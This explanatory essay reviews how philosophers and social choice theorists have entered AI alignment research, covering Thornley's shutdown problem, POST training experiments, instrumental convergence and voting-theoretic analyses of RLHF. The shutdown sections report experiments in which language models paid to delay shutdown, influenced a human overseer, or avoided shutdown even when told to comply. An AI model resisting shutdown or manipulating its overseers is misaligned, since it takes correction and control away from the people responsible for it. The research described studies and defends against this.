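### The 2023 philosophy fellowship

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran a fellowship for philosophers in 2023. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended a grant of $1,433,000 that paid for the fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well models withstand inputs designed to fool them), and prizes in safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022.

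The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) argued that AI safety was too young to have clear concepts and that philosophers are trained to clarify them. Its philosophy fellowship took doctoral students, postdocs and professors. Of the thirteen guest speakers listed in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, nine were philosophers or ethicists and four were AI researchers.

The fellows wrote eighteen papers, on subjects such as how to interpret models and what might happen if several powerful AI systems competed. Even if the whole grant had gone to the fellowship, the spending would come to about $80,000 a paper. Fellows also organised workshops, including one that received $50,000 to bring technical and conceptual researchers together. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a fellow, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, edited a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety.

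Most of the published papers appeared in philosophy journals. *Philosophical Studies* accepted D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), on whether AI systems that followed a duty-based morality would be safe, and papers by at least three other participants. Jacqueline Harding's paper on what it means for a language model to represent something appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*.

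Philosophers outside the fellowship have also written about AI safety. Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue in *Philosophical Studies* that making AI safe conflicts with giving it fully human abilities. In a paper listed on PhilArchive, a repository of philosophy papers, Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that some safety measures could make a catastrophe worse. The fellowship's own papers have drawn replies mainly from other philosophers. The main exception is Elliott Thornley's work on shutting AI systems down, which led to machine learning experiments.

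### Why an AI agent might resist shutdown

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Nate Soares and colleagues had posed the problem in 2015 and proved results about agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents.

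The first theorem links what an agent prefers to what it does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, and the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average. If the agent can interfere to reduce the chance of a press to 10%, interfering is worth 9.4, so it interferes. An agent that valued shutting down more than staying on would try to get the button pressed.

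An agent with no preference either way would do neither. The second theorem suggests that such agents will be rare if their preferences are complete, which roughly means that any tie between two options is exact. If an agent finds a long run and a short run equally good, a slight improvement to the long run makes the agent prefer it. An agent that notices enough differences to be useful will rarely face an exact tie.

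The third theorem shows that a patient agent will accept losses now to influence whether someone presses the button later, and the more patient it is, the greater the losses it will accept. Developers want patient agents because long projects require them, so usefulness conflicts with safety.

Thornley used the theorems as a checklist. An agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so a designer can look for conditions that an agent could violate and still be useful.

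### Incomplete preferences as a solution

Thornley chose to give up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) illustrates incomplete preferences with someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips improves the mint, but the person may still have no preference between it and pistachio. If so, their preferences are incomplete.

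The proposal is to train an agent that prefers better results to worse ones when two runs last equally long, but has no preference between runs of different lengths, no matter how much better the longer run's results are. Thornley calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one possible "life" of the agent. Lacking a preference here means choosing at random, which is a behaviour engineers can train.

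Real agents rarely know how long they will run, so Thornley then proved that POST, with some further conditions, makes an agent neutral. A neutral agent never pays to make one length more likely than another. One test prompt in the later experiments asks a model to draft a mayor's speech:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
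| Leave shutdown alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend effort delaying it | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its average score delays shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time. Delaying loses it a point whether shutdown comes early or late, so it doesn't delay.

A standard objection in decision theory is that incomplete preferences can be exploited. Someone holding mint ice cream with chocolate chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off than when they started. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider it irrational to stick to a plan in this way, but an engineer only needs to know that an agent can do it.

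Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to align an agent fully or to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. POST should be easier to train than either of these because it is simple and developers can easily observe how long an agent ran.

### The training experiments

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the idea on simple agents that move around a grid collecting coins. Each grid has a button that delays the end of the run. The agent plays the same grid many times without being able to tell which round it is in, and the reward for a coin is

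$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

Here $c$ is the coin's value, $m$ is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, $i$ is the round, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $N$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length. The constant $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, so repeating a length lowers the reward. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long run in both of the first two rounds, choosing the long run again earns it 0.9 times the basic reward, and choosing the short run earns it 1.11 times. Because the agent cannot keep track of its past choices, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues proved that this policy is best and found that the trained agents learned to follow it.

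In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) moved to neural networks and then to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On new grids, the networks collected about 74% of the coins available for their chosen length. Networks trained with an ordinary reward collected 64–67%, although they did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting at random kept the first group from memorising particular grids.

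They trained the language models on 2,048 prompts that offered a choice between runs of fixed lengths, then tested them on 500 prompts like the mayor's speech, where paying could change the odds:

| | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 42% | 53% |
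| Llama, after training | 23% | 0% |

The models had not been trained on choices of this kind, so the result supports Thornley's prediction that POST leads to neutrality. But a neutral agent would never give something up to influence shutdown, and these models still gave that option a probability of 23–30%. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer 47% of the time after training, down from 91%. These experiments all used multiple-choice questions about imaginary tasks, so they are weak evidence about how a capable agent would act if it could really stop its operators.

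### Whether the problem and the solution are real

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), also by a philosopher, is the most detailed criticism of this work. Thorstad doubts that the theorems support fears of catastrophe. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that something has gone wrong, so an agent that cared even moderately about human preferences might then want to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when asked.

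Thorstad makes a similar point about experiments. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time. When a prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining to them how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance reflected unclear instructions.

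These objections are strongest for roughly aligned agents. They do less to answer Thornley, who wants a safeguard for misaligned agents. An agent that did not care about human preferences could understand a request perfectly and still resist it.

Thorstad's second criticism is that POST makes agents less useful. If an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button and collect two coins in five steps, an ordinary agent presses the button, but a POST agent presses it only half the time. It would still press it only half the time if the longer run offered more coins, so the loss has no upper limit. The experiments' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares the agent only with the best possible run of the length it chose.

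Some of this loss is intended, because an agent that always extends its own run to get more done might resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues also expect real agents to face uncertain run lengths, where they would be neutral instead of choosing at random. But a user may want an agent to ask for more time to finish a job. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure how much useful work would be lost under their method, but have not yet done so.

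### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

Fellows also re-examined one of the field's founding arguments. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that an AI with almost any goal would try to preserve itself and gain resources. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goals give each outcome a random score between 0 and 1, it will prefer to stay on 75% of the time. But if chance decides which of the three it gets, it will prefer to stay on only half the time.

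In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also imagined an agent with randomly chosen desires, and found that rational choice favours preserving those desires, as Bostrom had proposed, and leaving less to chance. Gallow explained in a forum reply that these tendencies can conflict. Seeking power gives an agent more plans to choose from but usually makes the result less predictable, and Gallow had no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular case.

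Tarsney defended part of the original argument. He defined power in several ways and proved that, to varying degrees, each kind is useful for most goals. He also proved that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give it. For example, whether a million dollars or a large computer gives an agent more power may depend on what it wants. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal.

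Other philosophers questioned the remaining parts. Sharadin, another fellow, argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which conflicts with one of the tendencies Gallow accepted. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say the question is still under investigation. They add that AI systems might have more reason to seek power if people routinely replaced them and frustrated their goals.

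The main disagreement is over whether randomly chosen goals are a good model of the goals an AI learns in training. A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have performed well in training. Thorstad objects that models generalise, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either. This seems right about current language models, and it limits what arguments that assume random goals can predict. The dispute has made a founding claim of the field narrower and more precise, but it hasn't given developers a different way to train or test a model.

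### An argument about who had the idea first

The fellows posted drafts to the Alignment Forum for comment, in a series called *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. One was an early version of *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024), which proposes giving an AI the single final goal of shutting itself down. The AI's developers would block access to its off-switch and grant access in return for useful work. If the AI became able to get around the block, it would shut itself down instead of doing harm.

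Several forum users replied that people had proposed this before. Goldstein asked for a source. One well-known critic answered that he had not kept track of the idea because it wasn't useful. Another remembered years of discussion, mostly in comment threads, but didn't have a link. A philosopher at CAIS objected that a journal referee who suspects a paper is unoriginal has to find the earlier publication or drop the complaint. Academic philosophers don't count an idea as part of a field's shared knowledge until someone can cite it.

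The critics were partly right, because a published source did exist. Thornley and colleagues later credited the idea to Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) as well as to Goldstein and Robinson. But the newcomers could not have learned about the 2016 paper from the replies.

The critics also raised problems more important than who had the idea first. An AI that wanted to be shut down might do something terrible so that people would shut it down, and it is unclear what "itself" means for a system that runs as many copies. Soares and colleagues had already described the first problem, and the draft had tried to answer it. Forum users cared more about whether the idea worked than about who had published it, whereas the philosophers wanted a record that others could check. A recruit who meets the forum's standard without warning could easily conclude that the field is hostile. A reviewer who knew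 the old discussions could have prevented much of the argument.

### Philosophers inside AI companies

Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) names four philosophers at Anthropic, including Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and five at Google DeepMind, including Iason Gabriel. In July it added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic from the University of Texas to work on "alignment and character". NDTV's *Google DeepMind Hires 'Philosopher' To Work On Machine Consciousness* reports that Google DeepMind also hired Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher, to work on machine consciousness under the job title "Philosopher". The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2026 that the company had "just hired a whole bunch" of philosophers.

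Some of their work directly affects how companies train models. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, published in January 2026, that describes the character and values the company wants them to have. Askell was its main author and Carlsmith helped write it. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that alignment is partly a philosophical problem and that AI systems will themselves need to do philosophy the way people do.

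Other philosophers work as consultants. Samuel Elgin described the job in a comment on the Daily Nous list. He gives a model a moral dilemma, presses it on the weak points in its answer, and writes a report for the company on how well it reasoned. He is not involved in the programming.

The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that critics suspect companies of "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers to look responsible. The constitution is better evidence of philosophers' influence than their job titles are, because it is part of how Anthropic trains its models. But Askell and Carlsmith had both written about AI risk for years before it appeared, so they are examples of what philosophers can do in alignment, not of what recruiting newcomers achieves.

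### How well recruiting philosophers has worked

Philosophers have produced alignment research, with strong uptake among other philosophers and modest uptake among engineers. A machine-learning journal published the first shutdown experiments, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* appears in the listings of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. But Cullen and colleagues present the method as one AI companies could use, not one they already use. The change in practice has come from philosophers employed by AI companies, mostly those who already knew the field.

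The fellowship's effect on careers is harder to judge. Thornley now works at MIT, and Robert Long, another philosopher who worked at CAIS, runs Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the welfare of AI systems. Kirk-Giannini has continued to publish on AI safety, including a review in *Artificial Intelligence* of where philosophers can contribute (D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2025). But according to Rutgers University, he had held a post there since 2019 and had begun to study AI as a graduate student, so his career doesn't show that the fellowship created a lasting job or changed his direction. For philosophers without such a post, one commenter on the Daily Nous list, who was finishing a doctorate in AI ethics, found that most openings at AI companies required programming experience.

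The best argument for recruiting philosophers is the work on the shutdown problem. Decision theorists had studied incomplete preferences for decades, and Thornley's use of them determined how engineers trained an agent. This is integration in the strict sense, and it required a specialist who knew which assumption to drop. The theorems circulated in 2023, the first experiments followed in 2024, and the language-model results came in 2026, so a funder who judged the fellowship after one year would have seen only theory.

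The best counterargument is that this is one success among eighteen papers, and the fellowship may not have been necessary for it. Thornley mentions in a forum post, *The Shutdown Problem*, that he had also entered the proposal in a contest, the AI Alignment Awards. A prize for solving a defined problem might have attracted the same idea for less money. Most of the other papers clarified or criticised arguments about AI risk, which is valuable if those arguments guide what researchers work on, but gives engineers little to build. The record suggests that a funder who wants to change how developers train models would do better to recruit philosophers with formal skills, and give them a specific problem and engineers to work with, than to invite philosophers in general.

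## Social choice theorists in alignment research

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, as an election does. Since 2023, researchers have used it to show that RLHF already behaves like a voting rule, and that this rule sometimes gives results few developers would choose. Many of the social choice theorists involved were already computer scientists, so moving into alignment was a smaller change for them than for most of the philosophers in the CAIS fellowship.

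### Why RLHF is a voting problem

In RLHF, a single reward model learns from many people's comparisons of answers and gives each answer one score, so training settles disagreements among those people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the loss function (the formula that training minimises) a "hidden ballot box".

Suppose a chatbot could give three answers to a question. 60% of people rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often people prefer each answer to each of the others:

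| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the highest total because everyone prefers it to C. The voting rule that chooses the answer with the highest total is called the Borda count. If the developer removes C, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

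*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count when the reward model's input omits what makes people's judgments differ. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

The reason is that the best-fitting scores $r$ satisfy

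$$\sum_{b} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b} p(a \succ b)$$

for every answer $a$. The right-hand side is the answer's total in the table, and the left-hand side is the total that the reward model predicts, where $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The model has to match each answer's total, but it can get individual pairs wrong. In the example, it would score B about 0.3 above A and predict that 58% of people prefer B to A. The true figure is 40%.

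This doesn't make B a bad choice, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains that the Borda count favours compromises, and that its critics think it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. The problem is that developers may be using the Borda count without having decided to.

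They can also switch rules by accident. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI developers reduce each split judgment to a majority vote before they train the reward model. In the example, the data would then record only that A beats both B and C and that B beats C. A would win because the rule is now Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. A step that looks like data cleaning can therefore change which answer the chatbot learns to give.

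### What comparisons leave out

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from high-income families and prefer answers without information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little reading, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

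A proof shows that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone. Standard preference learning still ranks answers correctly if the value of each answer varies across people in the same way. Answers about the Pell Grant break this condition because they matter far more to some students than to others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the problem on real data, using a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpful answers and half reward harmless ones, but the data given to the reward model doesn't label which are which. They then compared how reward models scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher 4% of the time, compared with 25% for a model trained on everything. When they instead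 trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of that range, the rate fell from 25% to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%. The test covered reward models, not finished chatbots, but it shows that hidden disagreement has practical effects.

Much of the later work builds on a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who are machine-learning researchers. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics behind it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players, and list several later rediscoveries. The result is therefore evidence for importing ideas from social choice theory, but not for recruiting its specialists.

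### The call for social choice theorists

An early attempt to apply the theory, *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023), used Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to reach a pessimistic result about RLHF. Arrow showed that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. One condition requires the group's choice between A and B to depend only on how people rank A against B. The Borda count violates this condition in the example, because removing C changes the winner.

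Social choice theorists usually take Arrow's theorem as a reason to compare imperfect voting rules. In December 2023 some of them met alignment researchers at a workshop in Berkeley. The resulting position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), had twelve authors, including computer scientists, philosophers and a mathematician. It gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules each put a different option first.

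Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should decide openly who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. One of their proposals is to ask a jury to rank the answers to each prompt, then combine the rankings with a rule the developer has chosen, before training the reward model. Another is to train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then simulate a vote among a representative sample of them. A third treats principles as the voters. For example, applying "be helpful" and "be harmless" from a constitution might produce different rankings of the same answers.

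They also warned about strategic voting. Suppose three people rate an answer out of 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. The first person can lower the average to 4, closer to their own view, by giving a 0. If the developer used the median, the result would be 6 either way. Siththaranjan and colleagues had noted the same incentive to misreport under the Borda count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive, such as following the preferences of one person chosen at random.

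The position paper proved no theorems and tested no systems. Its predictions that voting theory would make AI fairer, more accurate and more widely accepted were reasonable but unproven.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

The Borda count respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that RLHF can lose even this property, because a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared.

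Ge and colleagues' theorem assumes that the reward model scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed numerical features, that each person's preferences work the same way with different weights, and that the developer knows everyone's complete ranking. Under these assumptions, they constructed a case in which every person prefers one answer but the trained reward model scores another higher. This happens with the standard loss function and many similar ones. The reward model can also contradict the majority even when different weights would have matched the majority's preference on every pair of answers.

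Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show the cause with just one person. Here is a version with numbers. The person values an answer at half its first feature plus all of its second, and training can choose any weights whose squares add up to 1:

| | First feature | Second feature | Value to the person | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
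| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | −0.05 |

Answer A differs from B and C mostly in the first feature, and these large differences dominate the training. The reward model therefore puts almost all its weight on that feature and ranks C below B, although the only person it learned from prefers C to B. With several people, no one needs to impose the limit on the weights, because disagreement about a pair has a similar effect: training then penalises a large difference in scores, whichever answer scores higher.

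A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that it persists when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and in some small neural networks. The problem disappears when the score is a simple weighted sum and the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and by the same amount. Real data would never be that regular, but the result suggests developers could reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which answers people compare.

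Ge and colleagues proposed a rule that avoids both failures. Among the answers the reward model can rank first, the rule chooses the one that wins the most majority contests, then fills each later place in the same way. It never reverses a unanimous preference. A computer can apply the rule efficiently, but they described their results as theoretical and did not claim that the rule would train better chatbots. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) has since examined the trade-offs of imposing such conditions on a reward model.

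These theorems prove that failures are possible, not that they are common. Developers also often adjust the features during training instead of keeping them fixed. Halpern and colleagues, several of whom helped prove the original theorem, call the fixed-feature model an "analytically convenient special case".

### Near-copies of an answer

Everyone in the first example ranks C directly below B, as they might if C were a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. If so, B beat A only because someone added a worse version of B to the list. Voting theorists call such options clones. Clones are rare in elections but very common in language model output, and theorists have known for decades that they can change the result of a Borda count.

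Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that standard reward learning has this weakness and proposed a correction, which Halpern and colleagues describe. The correction weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other candidate. Ten paraphrases of an answer then together have roughly the influence of one answer. The guarantee assumes that people value similar answers similarly, so it wouldn't cover a near-copy that everyone could tell was worse. The developer also has to decide what makes two answers similar.

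Specialists had an advantage here because they already knew this weakness of the Borda count. An engineer who had never read about voting might well have tried to fix it by deleting exact duplicates, which would leave the paraphrases in place.

### How much average welfare RLHF can lose

Breaking an axiom may not hurt anyone. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the harm directly in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assumed that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that users usually but not always pick the answer worth more to them. The parameter β sets how reliably they do so. At β = 5, a user choosing between answers worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and assumes the developer has unlimited comparisons.

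A method's distortion is the best average value that any model could achieve, divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst possible case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

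The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At β = 5, nearly all of the minority choose A over any other answer, and so do 38% of the majority, because their preference against A is weak. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, so the data don't distinguish A from the other answers, even though A is worth 0.20 on average and the others only 0.08.

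RLHF can do worse than this limit. If the developer doesn't restrict how far the model moves from its starting point, the distortion is at most the square of the formula, or about 6.4 when β is 5. RLHF is then guaranteed only about 16% of the best possible average, compared with 39% for a method that reaches the limit.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the worst case much worse. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but may rank two common answers in the wrong order. Because the penalty stops the model from switching to the rare answer, it settles on the worse of the two common ones. In cases like this, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

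Such cases require a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a partial rebuttal that Haghtalab later co-wrote with Oko, Ulichney and others, studies RLHF with limits on how extreme the rewards can be. Its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is therefore best read as a warning about how developers collect comparisons, not an estimate of how badly existing chatbots serve their users.

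The theory also suggests an inexpensive improvement: developers could record which comparisons came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how many people hold each set of preferences. One comparison each is not enough, however many people take part, so collecting more comparisons without linking those from the same person would not provide this information.

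### Lotteries over answers

Another approach, the maximal lottery, replaces the single score with a probability of giving each answer. These probabilities ensure that people prefer the lottery's answer at least half the time when it is compared with an answer chosen any other way. In the first example, the lottery always gives A, because A wins every majority contest.

Sometimes no answer beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so for any fixed choice, a majority prefers one particular alternative. The maximal lottery gives each answer a third of the time.

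Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in the 1980s. According to Halpern and colleagues, other researchers later rediscovered it under at least two names, once in voting theory and once in machine learning. Munos and colleagues (2024) proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do well in comparisons against competing versions of itself. For a single prompt and a fixed list of answers, this method produces a maximal lottery if there is no penalty for drifting from the reference model.

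*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero and colleagues, 2025) argued for using maximal lotteries in alignment and tested a training method based on them. When a simulated population's preferences among three colours formed a cycle, the language model learned to name each colour about 33% of the time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proved that Nash learning always gives the answer that beats every other by majority, if there is one. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion under their assumptions, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

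Nash learning isn't better in every case. In the first example it picks A, the last choice of 40% of people. If they strongly dislike A and the other 60% barely prefer it to B, the Borda count's choice of B is better on average. Near-copies can still change the lottery. As *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes, the method guarantees a win rate of only one half against other models, so many people may prefer a different answer to the one they get.

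### Do people who compare answers vote?

One objection is that people who compare answers aren't voting. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, describe how the two settings differ and discuss how this changes what the classic theorems mean. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and each voter can consider all of them. A reward model learns from a few people's judgments of a few answers, then has to score new answers to new prompts on behalf of everyone else. The reward model is then used to train a chatbot, which may not share its properties.

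Ge and colleagues partly answered this by including the need to generalise in their model. They also assumed that the developer knows everyone's full ranking, which strengthens their negative results because standard methods fail even with more information than a developer would really have. Their positive results are harder to apply because the proposed rule requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, and a developer could only estimate this from a sample.

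A related problem is that developers often ask raters to apply a standard, such as helpfulness, rather than state their own preferences. A rater checking a proof is more like a juror than a voter. Ge and colleagues accept that treating disagreement as error is reasonable when people are making noisy guesses about one right answer. The axioms matter more when people disagree because their values differ, so the case for social choice theory is stronger for politics or religion than for mathematics and programming.

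A better voting rule also wouldn't fix an unrepresentative group of raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on the judgments of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not reflect society's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues raise the same problem and suggest borrowing from research on selecting citizens' assemblies.

### Are these the right axioms?

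The unanimity condition seems hard to reject but may rarely apply. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the more raters there are, the less likely they are to all agree. They think the condition fits better when the voters are a handful of principles. If one answer is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a reward model trained on those three principles should certainly prefer it. Halpern and colleagues defend the condition as a minimum standard, because a method that fails it ignores the clearest evidence of agreement people could give.

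The majority condition is more open to dispute, since it would require A to win the first example. Some of the conflict between RLHF and majority rule depends on how developers collect data. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues (2025) proved that RLHF respects majorities if only one person judges each pair. But the "majority" for each pair is then that one person. In the first example, a lone judge would choose B over A 40% of the time, in which case the data would record B as the winner. The result may help explain why RLHF looks consistent with its training data, but it doesn't show that RLHF follows the majority of the population.

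Conitzer and colleagues doubted that every democratic norm should carry over. Elections count all votes equally, for example, but an AI developer might reasonably give more weight to experienced raters.

### Is a single reward the right target?

If people want different things, developers could train separate models for different groups or adapt one model to each user, instead of looking for one reward that suits everyone. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who disagree about dinner and go to different restaurants. In the college example, a chatbot given a student's family income could answer without settling the disagreement about the Pell Grant.

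Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also can't settle decisions that affect everyone, such as whether a chatbot should help with dangerous chemistry. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a national government that wants one system for all its citizens. For such decisions, someone still has to choose a rule for combining preferences. Social choice theorists have also worked on alternatives. Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira (2025), for instance, designed a small set of reward models that together reproduce how often people disagree.

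### Whether developers have changed their rules

Social choice theory has influenced other researchers. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, published the position paper and the work on clones. NeurIPS published the papers by Ge and colleagues and by Gölz and colleagues, and ICLR published the paper by Hollender and Kraiczy. So AI developers are more likely to have seen this work than the CAIS fellows' papers in philosophy journals.

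Evidence of a change in practice is much weaker. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, from March 2026, describes some links between social choice and newer training methods as "preprint-level rather than settled practice". Halpern and colleagues report that several recent training methods use the same kind of self-play as Nash learning, but that doesn't show that any company uses these methods in a product. A company could also change how it combines judgments without announcing it.

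The widespread use of majority votes isn't evidence of influence either. Halpern and colleagues' examples include papers from 2020 and 2022, before most of this research began. The developers treated disagreement as noise and arrived at Copeland's rule unintentionally.

Conitzer and colleagues cite Anthropic's experiment with a constitution based on public input as a more principled way to choose an AI system's values. The experiment changed who had a say, while social choice theorems are mostly about how to combine people's judgments once they have been collected.

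### A short move from computer science

Social choice theorists produced a great deal of technical work on alignment within about three years. One explanation is that their field already overlapped with AI research. Computational social choice, which studies voting with the tools of computer science, has held a workshop every two years since 2006, and many of its members considered themselves AI researchers.

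The leading contributors' earlier papers support this explanation. Ariel Procaccia, who worked on the papers about axioms and clones, introduced the idea of distortion with Jeffrey Rosenschein in 2006, at a meeting on software agents. He published on voting and ethical decisions at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2018. He and two colleagues analysed which axioms hold when a computer learns from pairwise comparisons at NeurIPS in 2020, and the 2024 paper by Ge and colleagues builds directly on that work. Vincent Conitzer wrote about moral decision-making in AI for AAAI in 2017. These few papers suggest a short move and therefore a smaller pivot penalty, though they don't measure anyone's pivot.

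Distance between the fields can't be the whole explanation, because then the work could have started much sooner. Yet in 2024 Conitzer and colleagues wrote that little research had connected computational social choice to the alignment of modern AI. Then, in the eight months that Ge and colleagues spent on their paper, nine others appeared on similar themes. By that time, companies were training chatbots used by millions of people on the kind of data that voting theorists study. Both fields also already treated comparisons, rankings and scores as mathematical objects, so the problem needed little translation.

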